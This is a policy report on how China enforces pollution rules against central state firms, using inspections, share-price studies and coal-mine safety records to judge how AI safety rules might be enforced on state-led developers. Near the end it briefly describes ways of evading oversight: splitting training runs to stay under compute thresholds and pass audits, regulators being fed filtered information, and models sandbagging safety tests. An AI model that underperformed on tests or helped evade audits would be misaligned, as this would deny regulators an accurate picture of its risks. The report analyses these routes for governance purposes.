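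At Chinalco, the process took about two years. An inspection team spent a month there in September 2020. In November 2021, the ministry announced that 77 officials had been punished (Hou, *Inspection uncovers SOE violations*, 2021). By then, more than 150 executives of central firms had been punished since the company inspections began. In August 2022, Chinalco and China National Building Material reported progress in correcting their violations (China Daily, *Eco inspections bring more accountability*, 2022).

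These progress figures show that the firms were working through a list, but not whether a subsidiary that stopped falsifying its data in 2020 was still reporting honestly in 2024.

### The power generators in 2025

The power companies' longer public record makes it possible to look for repeated violations. In 2013, the ministry exposed Huaneng and Datang, among other companies, for faking their desulphurisation figures. Teams inspected those two and State Power Investment Corporation in 2025 and presented their findings that September.

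*Environmental inspection teams release findings* (Li, 2025) reports that some of the firms had incomplete management systems and weak control of energy use, and had been slow to retire outdated equipment. Some had also falsified environmental monitoring data. This shows that the kind of fraud exposed in 2013 still existed in at least one large central firm after ten years of central inspections. Li does not say which firm did what, or how many plants were involved, so the findings do not prove that the plants exposed in 2013 had offended again.

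The three firms had 45 working days to submit rectification plans to the Party centre and the State Council. According to China Net, the environment minister later said that serious violations had been greatly reduced, a category that seems to include falsified data at a central firm.

### What share prices can show

Investors lose money if they misjudge how strictly officials will enforce the rules, so share prices offer some evidence of what they expect. An event study measures a share's "abnormal return", the difference between its actual return and the return that its usual relationship with the market would predict:

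Abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

Suppose a share usually falls 1.2% when the market falls 1%. If it falls 3.2% on such a day, its abnormal return is −2%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days around an announcement.

*The Stock Market's Reaction to Strict Environmental Inspection* (Xie and Wang, 2020) applied this method to about 800 listed companies in heavily polluting industries. It covers the first full batch of provincial inspections in 2016, both when the teams arrived in July and when they presented their findings in November. The table shows the total abnormal return from ten trading days before each event to twenty days after it.

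| Companies | Teams arrive | Teams present findings |
|---|---|---|
| Private | −5.4% | −5.7% |
| State-owned | −1.9% | −2.9% |
| Small | −6.9% | −6.9% |
| Large | −0.9% | −2.0% |

Private companies lost significantly more than state-owned ones. Investors may have expected officials to go easier on state firms, but they may also have thought that the state would cover the costs or that state firms had better pollution controls. Company size could also explain the difference, because the gap between small and large companies was even wider, and Xie and Wang did not compare state and private companies of the same size.

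The inspections also may not have caused the losses. Companies lost about as much in provinces the teams were not visiting as in provinces they were visiting. Xie and Wang think the inspections frightened investors nationwide, which is plausible, but any other bad news for polluting industries in those weeks would have had the same effect.

The paper also concludes that political connections no longer protected polluters, but its figures are less clear. Companies with connections lost less than those without in both events, although most of the differences were not statistically significant.

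Mao and colleagues studied the inspections of the six central firms, which control 36 listed companies. The average abnormal return was −0.9% on the first trading day after the announcement and −1.1% on the next, both significant. For a company worth 10 billion yuan, the two falls add up to a loss of about 195 million yuan. The average fine in the first round of inspections and the return visits was only about 60,000 yuan, so investors must have been worried about something else, such as clean-up costs, lost production or the loss of official favour.

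This suggests that investors did not regard central firms as untouchable once a team had arrived. But the 36 companies provide much less evidence than 36 independent cases would, because they belong to only six groups and the announcements fell on only four dates. Twelve of the companies belong to China National Building Material. If something else had depressed building-materials shares that week, a third of the sample would have fallen together. The average loss over the three days around the announcement was 2.4%, which was not significant by the usual test, although three-quarters of the companies lost value.

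Mao and colleagues report a stronger reaction among heavy polluters. The median loss was 2.3% for heavy polluters, compared with 0.7% for the other firms. But the average loss was slightly smaller for heavy polluters, because a few of the other firms had large falls.

### What changed at the listed companies

Mao and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare listed companies controlled by central firms, based on whether their parent groups had been inspected. The data covered 2018 to 2022, with 4,739 quarterly observations. After an inspection, a company's environmental score rose by about 0.67 points on a scale of 0 to 10. That is about 30% of the average score of 2.2, but the increase is significant only at the 10% level.

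The score comes from a commercial database that rates companies on nine subjects, including environmental management, energy, water and waste. It does not measure smokestack emissions. A company could raise its score by writing better policies and publishing more about them, and an inspection that criticises a group's management system gives it good reason to do so.

The companies' environmental spending also rose. Mao and colleagues measured it from items in administrative expenses, such as landscaping and compensation for the use of natural resources, neither of which would do much to reduce sulphur dioxide.

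Profits also improved, and return on equity rose by 2.9 percentage points. Mao and colleagues think the inspections led companies to use their resources more efficiently. However, most of the inspected groups produce metals, chemicals or building materials, and metal prices rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. The study accounts for changes that affected all the companies in a given quarter, but its main comparison does not account for changes in particular industries.

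Uninspected companies in the same industries also improved. Mao and colleagues interpret this as firms learning from the inspected ones, but the same would be expected if the whole industry was doing well.

One result does support the idea that the parent group passed the pressure on to its listed companies. The environmental score rose by 1.4 points when the group controlled at least half of the listed company, compared with a statistically insignificant rise of about 0.5 points when it controlled less.

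### Making executives answer personally

Liu and colleagues studied lifelong liability for executives, which reached local state firms at different times but applied to all central firms from 2018. In their main estimate, a firm's chance of a violation fell by 2.8 percentage points.

The rules were designed mainly to prevent the loss of state assets. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rules affected pollution indirectly. After adoption, firms had better internal controls, invested more in environmental projects and applied for more green patents, though some of these results are only weakly significant.

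The year-by-year estimates raise a problem. They compare each period with the year just before a firm came under the system.

| Period | Change in the chance of a violation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Three or more years before | −3.7, not significant |
| Two years before | −2.7, not significant |
| Year of adoption | −3.9, not significant |
| One year after | −4.6 |
| Two years after | −5.2 |
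| Three or more years after | −7.6 |

Violations also seem to have been less common in the earlier years than in the year before adoption, by about as much as the main estimate of the reform's effect. If that year was unusually bad, part of the later fall was a return to normal. But the fall continued to grow, which a return to normal would not explain, so the reform may still have had an effect.

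The study has another limitation for central firms, because inspections of individual groups started only a year after the liability system began to apply to them. Either the inspections or the liability system could explain a later fall in their violations.

Liu and colleagues found a significant effect only in companies whose largest shareholder held a relatively small stake. This is almost the reverse of Mao and colleagues' result, in which inspections helped most where the parent group had firm control. Both could be right, because inspections may depend on a strong parent to pass the pressure on, while personal liability may matter most where no strong parent supervises the company. But Liu and colleagues did not test whether the effect differs between their two groups of companies, and the difference in environmental scores in Mao and colleagues' study is only weakly significant.

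### What SASAC rewards

Inspections and liability make polluting riskier, but managers also respond to the annual targets set by their owner, SASAC. Its headline targets for central firms in 2023 covered total profit, return on equity, debt, research spending, labour productivity and operating cash flow, but not environmental performance.

Measures that SASAC issued in 2022 make environmental results a separate part of the assessment of company heads. They allow SASAC to deduct points or lower a firm's grade for offences such as serious pollution incidents and falsified data. The measures go further than the criteria that Eaton and Kostka's interviewees described in 2011.

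A manager who saves money by leaving a scrubber off still contributes to the profit target, and loses points only if someone discovers the violation and SASAC considers it serious enough. The new criteria therefore make honest monitoring more important, but also give managers another reason to falsify the data.

### The minister's visit to Henan

In February 2023, the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, spent two days on a surprise inspection in Henan province. The ministry named six companies as the main violators, all state-owned. The South China Morning Post gives details of four. A chemical company, Henan Pingmei Shenma Jingbao, had failed to run its pollution controls properly, exceeded pollution limits and falsified its monitoring data. The steelmaker Wuyang had also exceeded the limits. Another steelmaker, Wugang Zhongjia, and the chemical company Xuchang Huaxin had ignored emergency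 restrictions during heavy pollution and falsified their production records.

A surprise visit avoids the main weakness of the month-long inspections, which is that plants have time to prepare. It can also catch false records that look convincing to officials in Beijing. But the ministry did not make clear what penalties the companies would face, if any. The naming of six state-owned firms is also not evidence that state firms in Henan broke the rules more often than private ones, since the minister may have chosen to visit mainly state plants.

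The newspaper does not identify any of the six as a central firm. The visit is therefore evidence that the ministry is willing to embarrass state firms in public, but it is little evidence of how the ministry treats central ones. Huang promised zero tolerance for companies that colluded with monitoring agencies to fake data, but in September 2026 he still called fraud by those agencies serious, according to Xinhua.

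### Has central protectionism weakened?

Central state firms have lost some of their protection from environmental enforcement. Inspectors have spent a month at both of the largest oil companies, and 336 people have been held accountable for violations at six other groups. Investors reacted as if an inspection team's arrival would cost a firm money. At Fengshan, an inspection led to the permanent closure of a polluting pond.

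The incentives behind the protection have changed less. SASAC still sets its main targets for profit and efficiency, and it shares responsibility for discipline with the firms. Most central firms have never had an inspection of their own. The 2025 findings suggest that fraud can continue in a large group even when its managers know that inspections exist. Central protectionism is much more visible than it was and probably somewhat weaker, at least for a firm under inspection, but no study yet shows that it has weakened in years without an inspection.

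Smokestack data could provide a better answer. Inspectors visited Huaneng and Datang in May 2025, but that batch did not include Huadian, another generator with a long record of violations. Researchers could compare hourly readings at similar plants of the three companies before the visit, during it and a year or two later. They would need to check the readings against satellite data, because the inspectors found false readings.

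## Who develops advanced AI in China and who enforces rules on it

State firms dominate much of China's heavy industry, but private companies make most of the country's best-known AI models. These companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi), Alibaba (Qwen) and ByteDance (Doubao). RAND's *Full Stack*, a study of Chinese industrial policy for AI, credits private firms' innovation with most of the industry's growth and says the state has helped through research, training and subsidised computing.

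AI companies in China compete fiercely. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, counts 5,100 AI firms in the country. When ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices within days. More than thirty provincial governments finance rival companies, often in ways that conflict with Beijing's priorities. Anhui province's AI plan openly cites competition between regions as the reason for its investments.

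### State money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project and at first took no outside money. By June 2026, according to Lin, it was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion in a round led by the state-backed National AI Fund. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that, according to registration records, the fund held only about 0.28% of the company in July, while an investment vehicle whose largest member was Tencent held 8.52%.

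More state money arrived in the next round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that a second vehicle now holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile, a central state firm, contributed about 7.7% of the money, which would give it an indirect stake of:

17.3% × 7.7% ≈ 1.3%

China Telecom, another central state firm, also invested. Investors from the two rounds together hold about a quarter of DeepSeek, if the earlier ones kept their shares. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, stayed in control through the first round. DeepSeek is therefore a private firm with some state shareholders.

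Those shareholders may have more influence than their stakes suggest. Lin reports that DeepSeek has favoured state-backed investors that can provide computing power, and attributes this more to a shortage of chips than to political loyalty. An investor that supplies computing power could have a lot of influence even with only 1.3% of the shares.

The government can also constrain a developer without owning a stake in it. In April 2026, regulators ordered the reversal of Meta's $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus. Lin describes this as the first time Beijing had used its security review of foreign investment to undo a completed deal.

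### What the state builds itself

The table groups the main developers by who owns or funds them.

| Developers | Owners or funders | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance | Founders and mostly private investors | The best-known general models |
| China Telecom, China Mobile | The national government, through SASAC | Computing centres and their own models |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Local government | Research, standards and training |
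| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | The Beijing city government and the science ministry | Alternatives to very large language models |

China Telecom can train a large model. It trained its TeleChat3 series on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using Huawei's Ascend chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware*. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, doubts that the telecom operators can compete without private partners. The operators' cloud services mainly serve government offices and other state firms, and so do China Telecom's models. MERICS analyst Rebecca Arcesati warns that separate models for each operator could waste scarce computing power.

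State firms and agencies have also spread their chips across small data centres. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the current Five-Year Plan describes years in which they built these centres on their own premises while competing for the same limited supply of chips.

SASAC's AI programme concentrates on infrastructure and industrial uses. In February 2026 its chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told central firms to become key providers of computing for AI and to spread the use of AI across industries (Ren, *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*, 2026). The same month, central firms formed a consortium for "embodied" AI, which controls robots and other machines. SASAC guided the project, and private companies, universities and research institutes also joined (CGTN, *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium*, 2026).

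Some state projects are more ambitious. In December 2025, China launched an AI system that can use the national supercomputing network to do scientific research without human oversight, according to The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026).

Military work is harder to assess. Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, but Lin finds that it affects some AI companies deeply and others barely. A private developer could therefore do important state-directed work even if the state owned none of its shares.

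### Is there a single state project?

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that China is making a coordinated national effort to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Johnson describes this effort as a top-priority project within the Party's increasingly centralised technology planning.

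State-funded research gives this some support. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that BIGAI openly aims at AGI and has recruited an elite team trained in China and the United States. Another CSET study describes a project in Wuhan to develop AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings. The project involves a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, Huawei and a local development zone, and there are plans to extend it nationwide.

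The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a race to AGI misleading and argues that China prioritizes long-term development. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 contains a phrase that may refer to AGI, but participants in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* point out that the phrase is ambiguous and takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

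The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a government can make AGI a priority without putting its chips and researchers into one project. There is much better evidence that China has made AGI a priority than that it has concentrated its resources in this way. Provinces finance rival developers, state firms train separate models, and BIGAI has chosen not to build the very large language models on which the leading companies rely.

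However, a secret project might not show up in this evidence, and Beijing could later direct private work more closely. It already blocks Chinese companies from buying some advanced American chips that they could otherwise legally import, so that they buy from Huawei instead.

### The regulators

The main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has ministerial rank. Unlike the environment ministry, the CAC is also a Party office. Its other name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and that commission is the Party body for internet policy. Local cyberspace offices investigate most cases and impose the penalties.

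The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) shares regulation with several ministries. It issued its 2023 rules on generative AI jointly with six other bodies, including the police and science ministries, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regulates the telecom operators.

The same agencies also promote AI. The CAC, the industry ministry (MIIT) and SASAC helped write the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a plan to spread AI through manufacturing. The regulator therefore worked on a growth policy with the owner of the central state firms. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Beijing has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders judged the economy and China's technological position.

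### The binding rules

China has no single AI law. Earlier plans envisaged one, but Chambers, a legal guide, reports that recent legislative work has favoured developing AI within existing laws. Legal scholars keep proposing drafts. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes one by a group based at Nanjing University as the third. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.)

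The most important rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. The April 2023 draft would have required every provider to obtain a security assessment before launch. The final version limits this requirement to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to the Library of Congress (2023). Providers of these services must also file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

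In practice, the requirement applies to the main developers. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* lists DeepSeek, SenseTime and Baidu among the companies that must pass a security assessment and complete two filings.

The penalties also became milder between the draft and the final version. PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) explains that officials removed the fines set out in the draft. They can still punish a provider under other laws. If no other law applies, they first tell the provider to correct the fault, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. Lin attributes the softer rules to pressure from industry.

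Since September 2025, providers have also had to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both visible labels and identifiers embedded in the file's metadata. The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, has a new clause on AI that commits the state to support AI research and strengthen risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* treats this clause as a sign of continued attention from policymakers. The clause does not set a specific safety test that developers must pass.

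Rules on AI companions, adopted in 2026, are much more detailed. They ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14. According to the University of Cologne's summary, the events that trigger a security assessment include launching a service, making a major technical change, and reaching one million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. A very capable model with only a few users would not reach the user thresholds.

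### Models that the public never uses

China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* do not apply to companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public (Article 2, ETO AGORA). The law firm Han Kun (2023) interprets this exemption as covering research and internal applications.

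The exclusion applies regardless of ownership. The rules cover a chatbot that China Telecom offers to the public but not a model that DeepSeek uses only for its own research. State developers may benefit from the exclusion more often, though, since many of their customers are government offices and other state firms. The text of Article 2 does not settle whether selling a model only to such customers counts as serving "the public".

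A military model is unlikely to be offered to the public, so the armed forces don't need a special exemption from these measures. Other laws treat the military separately. For example, the Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

Regulation also begins late in a model's development. A developer could train a dangerous model, use it to write software or do research, and finish that work before it had to file with the CAC under the 2023 measures. Laws on data and network security could still apply, but they were not designed to test what a model can do.

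### Voluntary frameworks and company promises

The main official guidance on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its second version is not binding, although it may preview future technical standards and regulations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It contains more than 30 measures covering the whole life of a system, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. One is a way to roll a model back to an earlier version during research and development, a stage that the 2023 measures do not cover.

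A third version followed in September 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that this version extends the guidance to open-source models and to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

Officials have begun to discuss more extreme risks. According to a September 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the regulator warned about loss of control over AI and the misuse of AI in biology. But *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In August 2026, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that the authorities were still mainly concerned with information security and politically sensitive content.

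Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* covers those from early 2025. But only five of ten leading developers published safety evaluations with any release over the past year, according to Concordia figures cited in Jewish World Review in September 2026. The Asia Society found that the leading labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, so the content of the binding rules is especially important.

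State backing does not always mean weaker safety practice. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab worked with Concordia on a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before a model's release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. The lab imposed this requirement on itself, so it could relax it.

### Penalties and campaigns

The CAC began a national campaign against AI violations in April 2026. The first phase targeted unregistered models, inadequate safety reviews, poor content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. The second focused on misuse, such as spreading false information, impersonating others and harming minors. Wang (2026) reports the first-phase results in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne*, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports the later ones.

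| | First phase, reported in July | Second phase, reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Over 14,000 websites, apps and agents removed | Over 2,400 websites and apps dealt with |
| Content | Over 6 million items deleted | Over 5.61 million items removed |
| Accounts | Over 26,000 blocked | Over 49,000 acted against |

The CAC is willing to remove AI products in large numbers. But the totals do not separate products that broke registration rules from those that only lacked a label. They also do not separate the products of companies that train their own models from those of small firms that build a website around someone else's model.

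Two cases that the CAC published on 15 September 2026 involve smaller services of this kind. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes a company in Jiangsu province that ran two websites giving access to several other developers' models without completing the required security assessment. The local cyberspace office issued a warning, ordered the company to correct the fault and took action against the staff responsible. In Sichuan, regulators took a chatbot and image generator offline because it had neither the required labels nor a security assessment.

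Large private companies have also faced penalties. Mills reports that the CAC sanctioned ByteDance's video editor, Jianying, and its image and video generator, Jimeng AI, for labelling violations.

These cases concerned content, labels and missing assessments. None involved a failure to test a model for dangerous abilities or to keep it under control, so we can infer little from them about how regulators would treat a developer whose model posed a much more serious risk.

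Refusals are harder to trace than penalties. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed their filings, but if a model never appears on a list, its developer may have been refused, may have withdrawn or may never have applied.

None of the targets named in these announcements is a state-owned developer. This is only weak evidence of leniency, because state developers have fewer popular consumer products and so fewer chances to break rules on public services. The campaign totals are also not broken down by owner and, like the 2016 shutdown figures, come without an overall total for comparison. The CAC did not name the companies in Jiangsu and Sichuan, and the owners of the 14,000 products removed in the first phase could include a state firm.

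## What the pollution record suggests for safety rules on state-led AI

No published study appears to have compared how Chinese regulators enforce AI rules against state and private developers. The pollution record can suggest what to expect, but applying findings about power plants and refineries to AI is this report's inference, except where a named author makes the comparison.

The essay *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, the closest published comparison, considers how China might carry out a proposed treaty that includes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI models. In one scenario, an AI lab becomes a "regional champion" that brings its province growth and prestige. Local officials then help the lab adjust its safety assessments, filter what regulators learn and delay inspections. The essay bases this scenario on Hebei and Shandong, where local governments under-reported emissions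 and disabled air monitors between 2013 and 2017.

According to the essay, this changed only when central inspection teams bypassed the local authorities. The before-and-after studies are less encouraging, since much of the fall in pollution around coal plants later reversed. The scenario also concerns a lab that local officials protect, but a state-led project could have more powerful protectors in Beijing.

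### Protection from the centre

The CAC, the main AI regulator, formally ranks at or above the head of a central state firm, but the local cyberspace offices that handle most cases rank much lower. In dealing with China Telecom, they would be in much the same position as Anqing's environmental bureau was with Sinopec. Even the CAC would have no authority over a project under the Central Military Commission.

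Managers would also weigh safety work against what their superiors reward. SASAC has told central state firms to become key providers of computing for AI. If SASAC also judged the heads of these firms by how capable their models were and how soon they were released, a manager who delayed a model for three months of safety tests would look worse than one who skipped the tests.

The central government may have its own reasons for leniency. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang points out in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. Zhang concludes that the state lacks a strong commitment to regulating these companies strictly, and that American limits on chip exports have weakened that commitment further. An analysis in Lawfare describes a related pressure,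 in which Beijing pushes local governments, companies, banks and research institutes in the same direction once it ranks a technology as strategic.

Central inspections work by letting Beijing overrule local officials who defy national policy. If the national leadership wants an AI model finished quickly, officials who shield its developer are carrying out national policy, so an inspection team from Beijing would have nobody to overrule.

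The leadership would have to give up much more to enforce a rule that stopped the training of China's best model than to enforce pollution rules. A refinery with working pollution controls still produces fuel, but stopping the training would deprive the state of the model it was paying for. So although central teams have inspected central state firms, including the two biggest oil companies, this doesn't show that the leadership would enforce such a rule on AI.

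Some safety measures would probably lapse once inspectors left. Karplus and Wu point out that the effect of a crackdown depends partly on how difficult or expensive it is to return to the old behaviour. A driver who slows down for a speed camera can easily speed up again. By the same reasoning, a developer that had built a more secure data centre would have little to gain by abandoning it. But monitoring how staff use a model, or setting aside computing power for safety tests, costs money every day, and the developer could stop as soon as nobody was checking.

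### Inspectors who stay

A regulator could avoid this problem by never leaving. That would be impractical for the roughly 30,000 plants with smokestack sensors, since even one resident inspector at each would mean 30,000 inspectors. If only ten developers could train the most capable models, twenty inspectors at each would come to 200. (Both staffing levels are invented.)

However, the number of developers could grow. *Local Detours* argues that it is becoming easier to build capable models that stay below limits on computing power. Resident inspectors might also become friendly with the developer or hope for a job there. Tirole's remedy is to move officials often, which would be harder if few people had the skills to judge an advanced model.

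*Local Detours* finds a hopeful precedent in civil nuclear power. China's nuclear authorities sit within Party-led ministries, so they are not independent, but they work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The essay concludes that competence and outside checks may be achievable for AI even if an independent regulator is not. AI is a harder case than nuclear power, though, because a trained model is a set of files and, unlike a reactor, can be copied.

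The Party's power over appointments could be even more useful, because the Party can end a manager's career without a fine or a court case. In Liu and colleagues' study, environmental violations fell after executives of state firms became personally liable for their decisions. Private companies choose their own heads, but many have internal Party committees, and *Local Detours* suggests that these could help enforce safety rules. But the same power would make matters worse if the Party promoted managers for speed.

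Shen and colleagues argue that repeated inspections deter large polluters between visits. Repeated inspections of AI developers would work the same way only if each team could find out what had happened since the previous visit. For pollution, smokestack sensors provide an hourly record. *Local Detours* lists possible equivalents for AI, including saving copies of a model at intervals during training and checking the training logs against the developer's declared computing power. Chinese data centres and chipmakers would have to adopt these methods, and officials would have to want the results.

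Beijing can be strict when it considers a risk important, as its control of online content shows. In April 2018, app stores temporarily removed ByteDance's news app Toutiao because it had circulated content that the authorities considered inappropriate. The authorities then made the company add human oversight to its algorithms. Angela Zhang believes that fear of losing control over public discussion has been the main reason for China's early AI rules.

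Enforcement has become more active since Zhang described it as lenient. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports a shift from writing rules to supervising companies. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the stricter enforcement largely to the rules on labelling AI-generated content. This fits the idea that companies most readily obey the rules that matter most to the central government. But because content is still the main concern, the stricter enforcement does not show that officials would enforce a rule on dangerous capabilities as firmly.

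### Coal mines and who controls their regulators

Coal mining is like AI, and unlike air pollution, in that its worst danger is a sudden accident. It also offers evidence on who should control the regulator. In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, Jia and Nie (2017) found that death rates were higher when provinces controlled the mines, especially where the responsible official was a native of the province. Their earlier version, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths* (2011), gives the details.

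The earlier version covers China's 94 "key" state mines, which produced nearly half of its coal in 2003. Until 1998, the central government both managed these mines and supervised their safety. In March 1998, it handed both tasks to the provinces. In February 2001, a new national agency took over safety supervision, but the provinces kept managing the mines.

Jia and Nie use data for 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005 to estimate that provincial control raised the death rate by about half its average of 2.5 deaths per million tonnes of coal. All the provinces took control at the same time, so another national change between 1998 and 2000 could explain part of the increase.

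Comparing provinces gives better evidence. Each province had a vice-governor in charge of safety, and Jia and Nie assumed that one born in the province would find it easier to collude with local mines. While the provinces controlled the mines, death rates were about twice as high under native vice-governors as under others, but before 1998 and after 2001 the difference was not significant. Because the gap appeared only when native vice-governors had power over the mines, they were probably not just worse at the job.

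The lesson for AI depends on who owns the developer. After 2001, a central agency supervised mines that the provinces managed, and death rates fell again. By analogy, a central AI regulator might supervise a lab well if a province or city owns it.

The years before 1998 are a closer match for a national AI project, because the central government both ran the mines and regulated them. Death rates were lower then than under provincial control, so central ownership was less dangerous than local collusion. But the data cannot show how many deaths the central government's conflict of interest caused, because they include no period in which an independent regulator supervised centrally managed mines.

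Death rates also differed greatly between types of mine. The table gives figures for 2000 from the labour rights group China Labour Bulletin.

| Type of mine | Deaths per million tonnes of coal |
|---|---|
| Key state mines | 1.9 |
| Local state mines | 4.4 |
| Township and village mines | 17.1 |

Township and village mines had nine times as many deaths per tonne as key state mines. Large mines tend to use more machinery, so they need fewer miners per tonne and would have fewer deaths per tonne even if every miner faced the same risk. The gap therefore doesn't show that regulators were stricter with state mines, but it is a reason not to assume that state ownership makes accidents more likely.

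China has since made its coal mines much safer. Deaths fell from 7,000 in 2002 to 245 in 2022, according to Hou Ruining of Jiemian, a Chinese news outlet. The government can therefore reduce accidents even in an industry the economy depends on. It did so partly by closing or reclassifying 90% of small independent pits, but that approach would not make a few large AI developers safer. Hou adds that strong demand and rising profits have led many mines to run near full capacity despite lax safety standards, and that some provincial governments have pressed them to keep up supplies.

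A gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi province killed at least 82 people in May 2026. Rescuers found that more than 100 of the miners underground were unregistered and had no tracking devices, according to Caixin Global's *China Mine Blast Exposes Illegal Labor, Untaxed Coal Trade* (2026). They worked in areas the monitoring system did not cover. Illegal sales of untaxed coal brought in an estimated 700 million yuan a year in profit. A regulator that monitored only an AI developer's declared data centres could likewise miss a model trained on undeclared chips.

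### Political connections and worker deaths

Executives' political connections can also make a company dangerous. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had held a high-level government post. Connected companies had two to three times as many workplace deaths per employee as other companies. Individual companies also had higher death rates when they had a connected executive than when they did not. Controlling for state ownership did not change the pattern.

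The connections seem to have helped companies avoid safety checks before an accident, but not punishment afterwards. Connected companies had fewer reported major safety violations than others in years without deaths, but the same rate in years with a fatal accident. Shares in connected companies fell by up to 9% relative to others in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, and the companies were less likely to employ connected executives in the following year.

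An AI developer with similar protection might escape serious checks until after an accident. Losing its protection then would deter other developers, but would not have prevented the first accident.

Changing officials' incentives seems to have made connected companies safer. In 2005, provinces began to adopt "no safety, no promotion" rules, under which officials could be promoted only if workplace deaths stayed within a target. Death rates then fell, mainly at connected companies. Fisman and Wang call this evidence only suggestive, because the provinces chose when to adopt the rules.

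They also found that connected companies received fewer pollution fines after the rules came in, possibly because the companies began using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead. A promotion rule for AI could have a similar side effect. If Beijing judged officials by the number of visible AI accidents, they might neglect safeguards whose absence nobody would notice, such as controls on how a developer uses its own models.

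### Measuring a dangerous capability

China has no legal limit for dangerous AI capabilities comparable to its limits on sulphur dioxide. Researchers can test for some of these capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer systems, but regulators have not agreed on which tests to use or what result should stop a model.

Richard Chen reported in July 2026, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, that the authorities had started to build a standard set of safety tests. The tests address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), neither of which is the kind of capability that could cause a catastrophe.

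China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, called CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that advises the government and represents China abroad, rather than a new agency to govern AI. It could help design better tests, but that would not give it the power to require developers to use them.

Without an agreed measure, leniency would be much harder to detect. Researchers can compare a plant's sensor readings with its fines, but an AI regulator could choose an easy test, leaving no recorded violation to find. A developer could also make its model perform badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

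Regulators could use computing power as a rough proxy for how dangerous an AI model is, because computing power is easier to measure. Officials already estimate a power station's sulphur dioxide emissions from the coal it burns in much the same way. *Local Detours* describes how this might fail. A lab could train several parts of a model separately, keep each one below the legal computing threshold, pass an audit, and then merge the parts into a far more capable system.

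People living near a data centre cannot tell what is being trained there, whereas residents in Guiyang could smell a factory's fumes and called an inspection team. Losing residents' complaints may matter less than this suggests, since Karplus and Wu found that residents did not tend to complain more about dirtier coal plants. The developer's own staff are the people most likely to notice a dangerous model.

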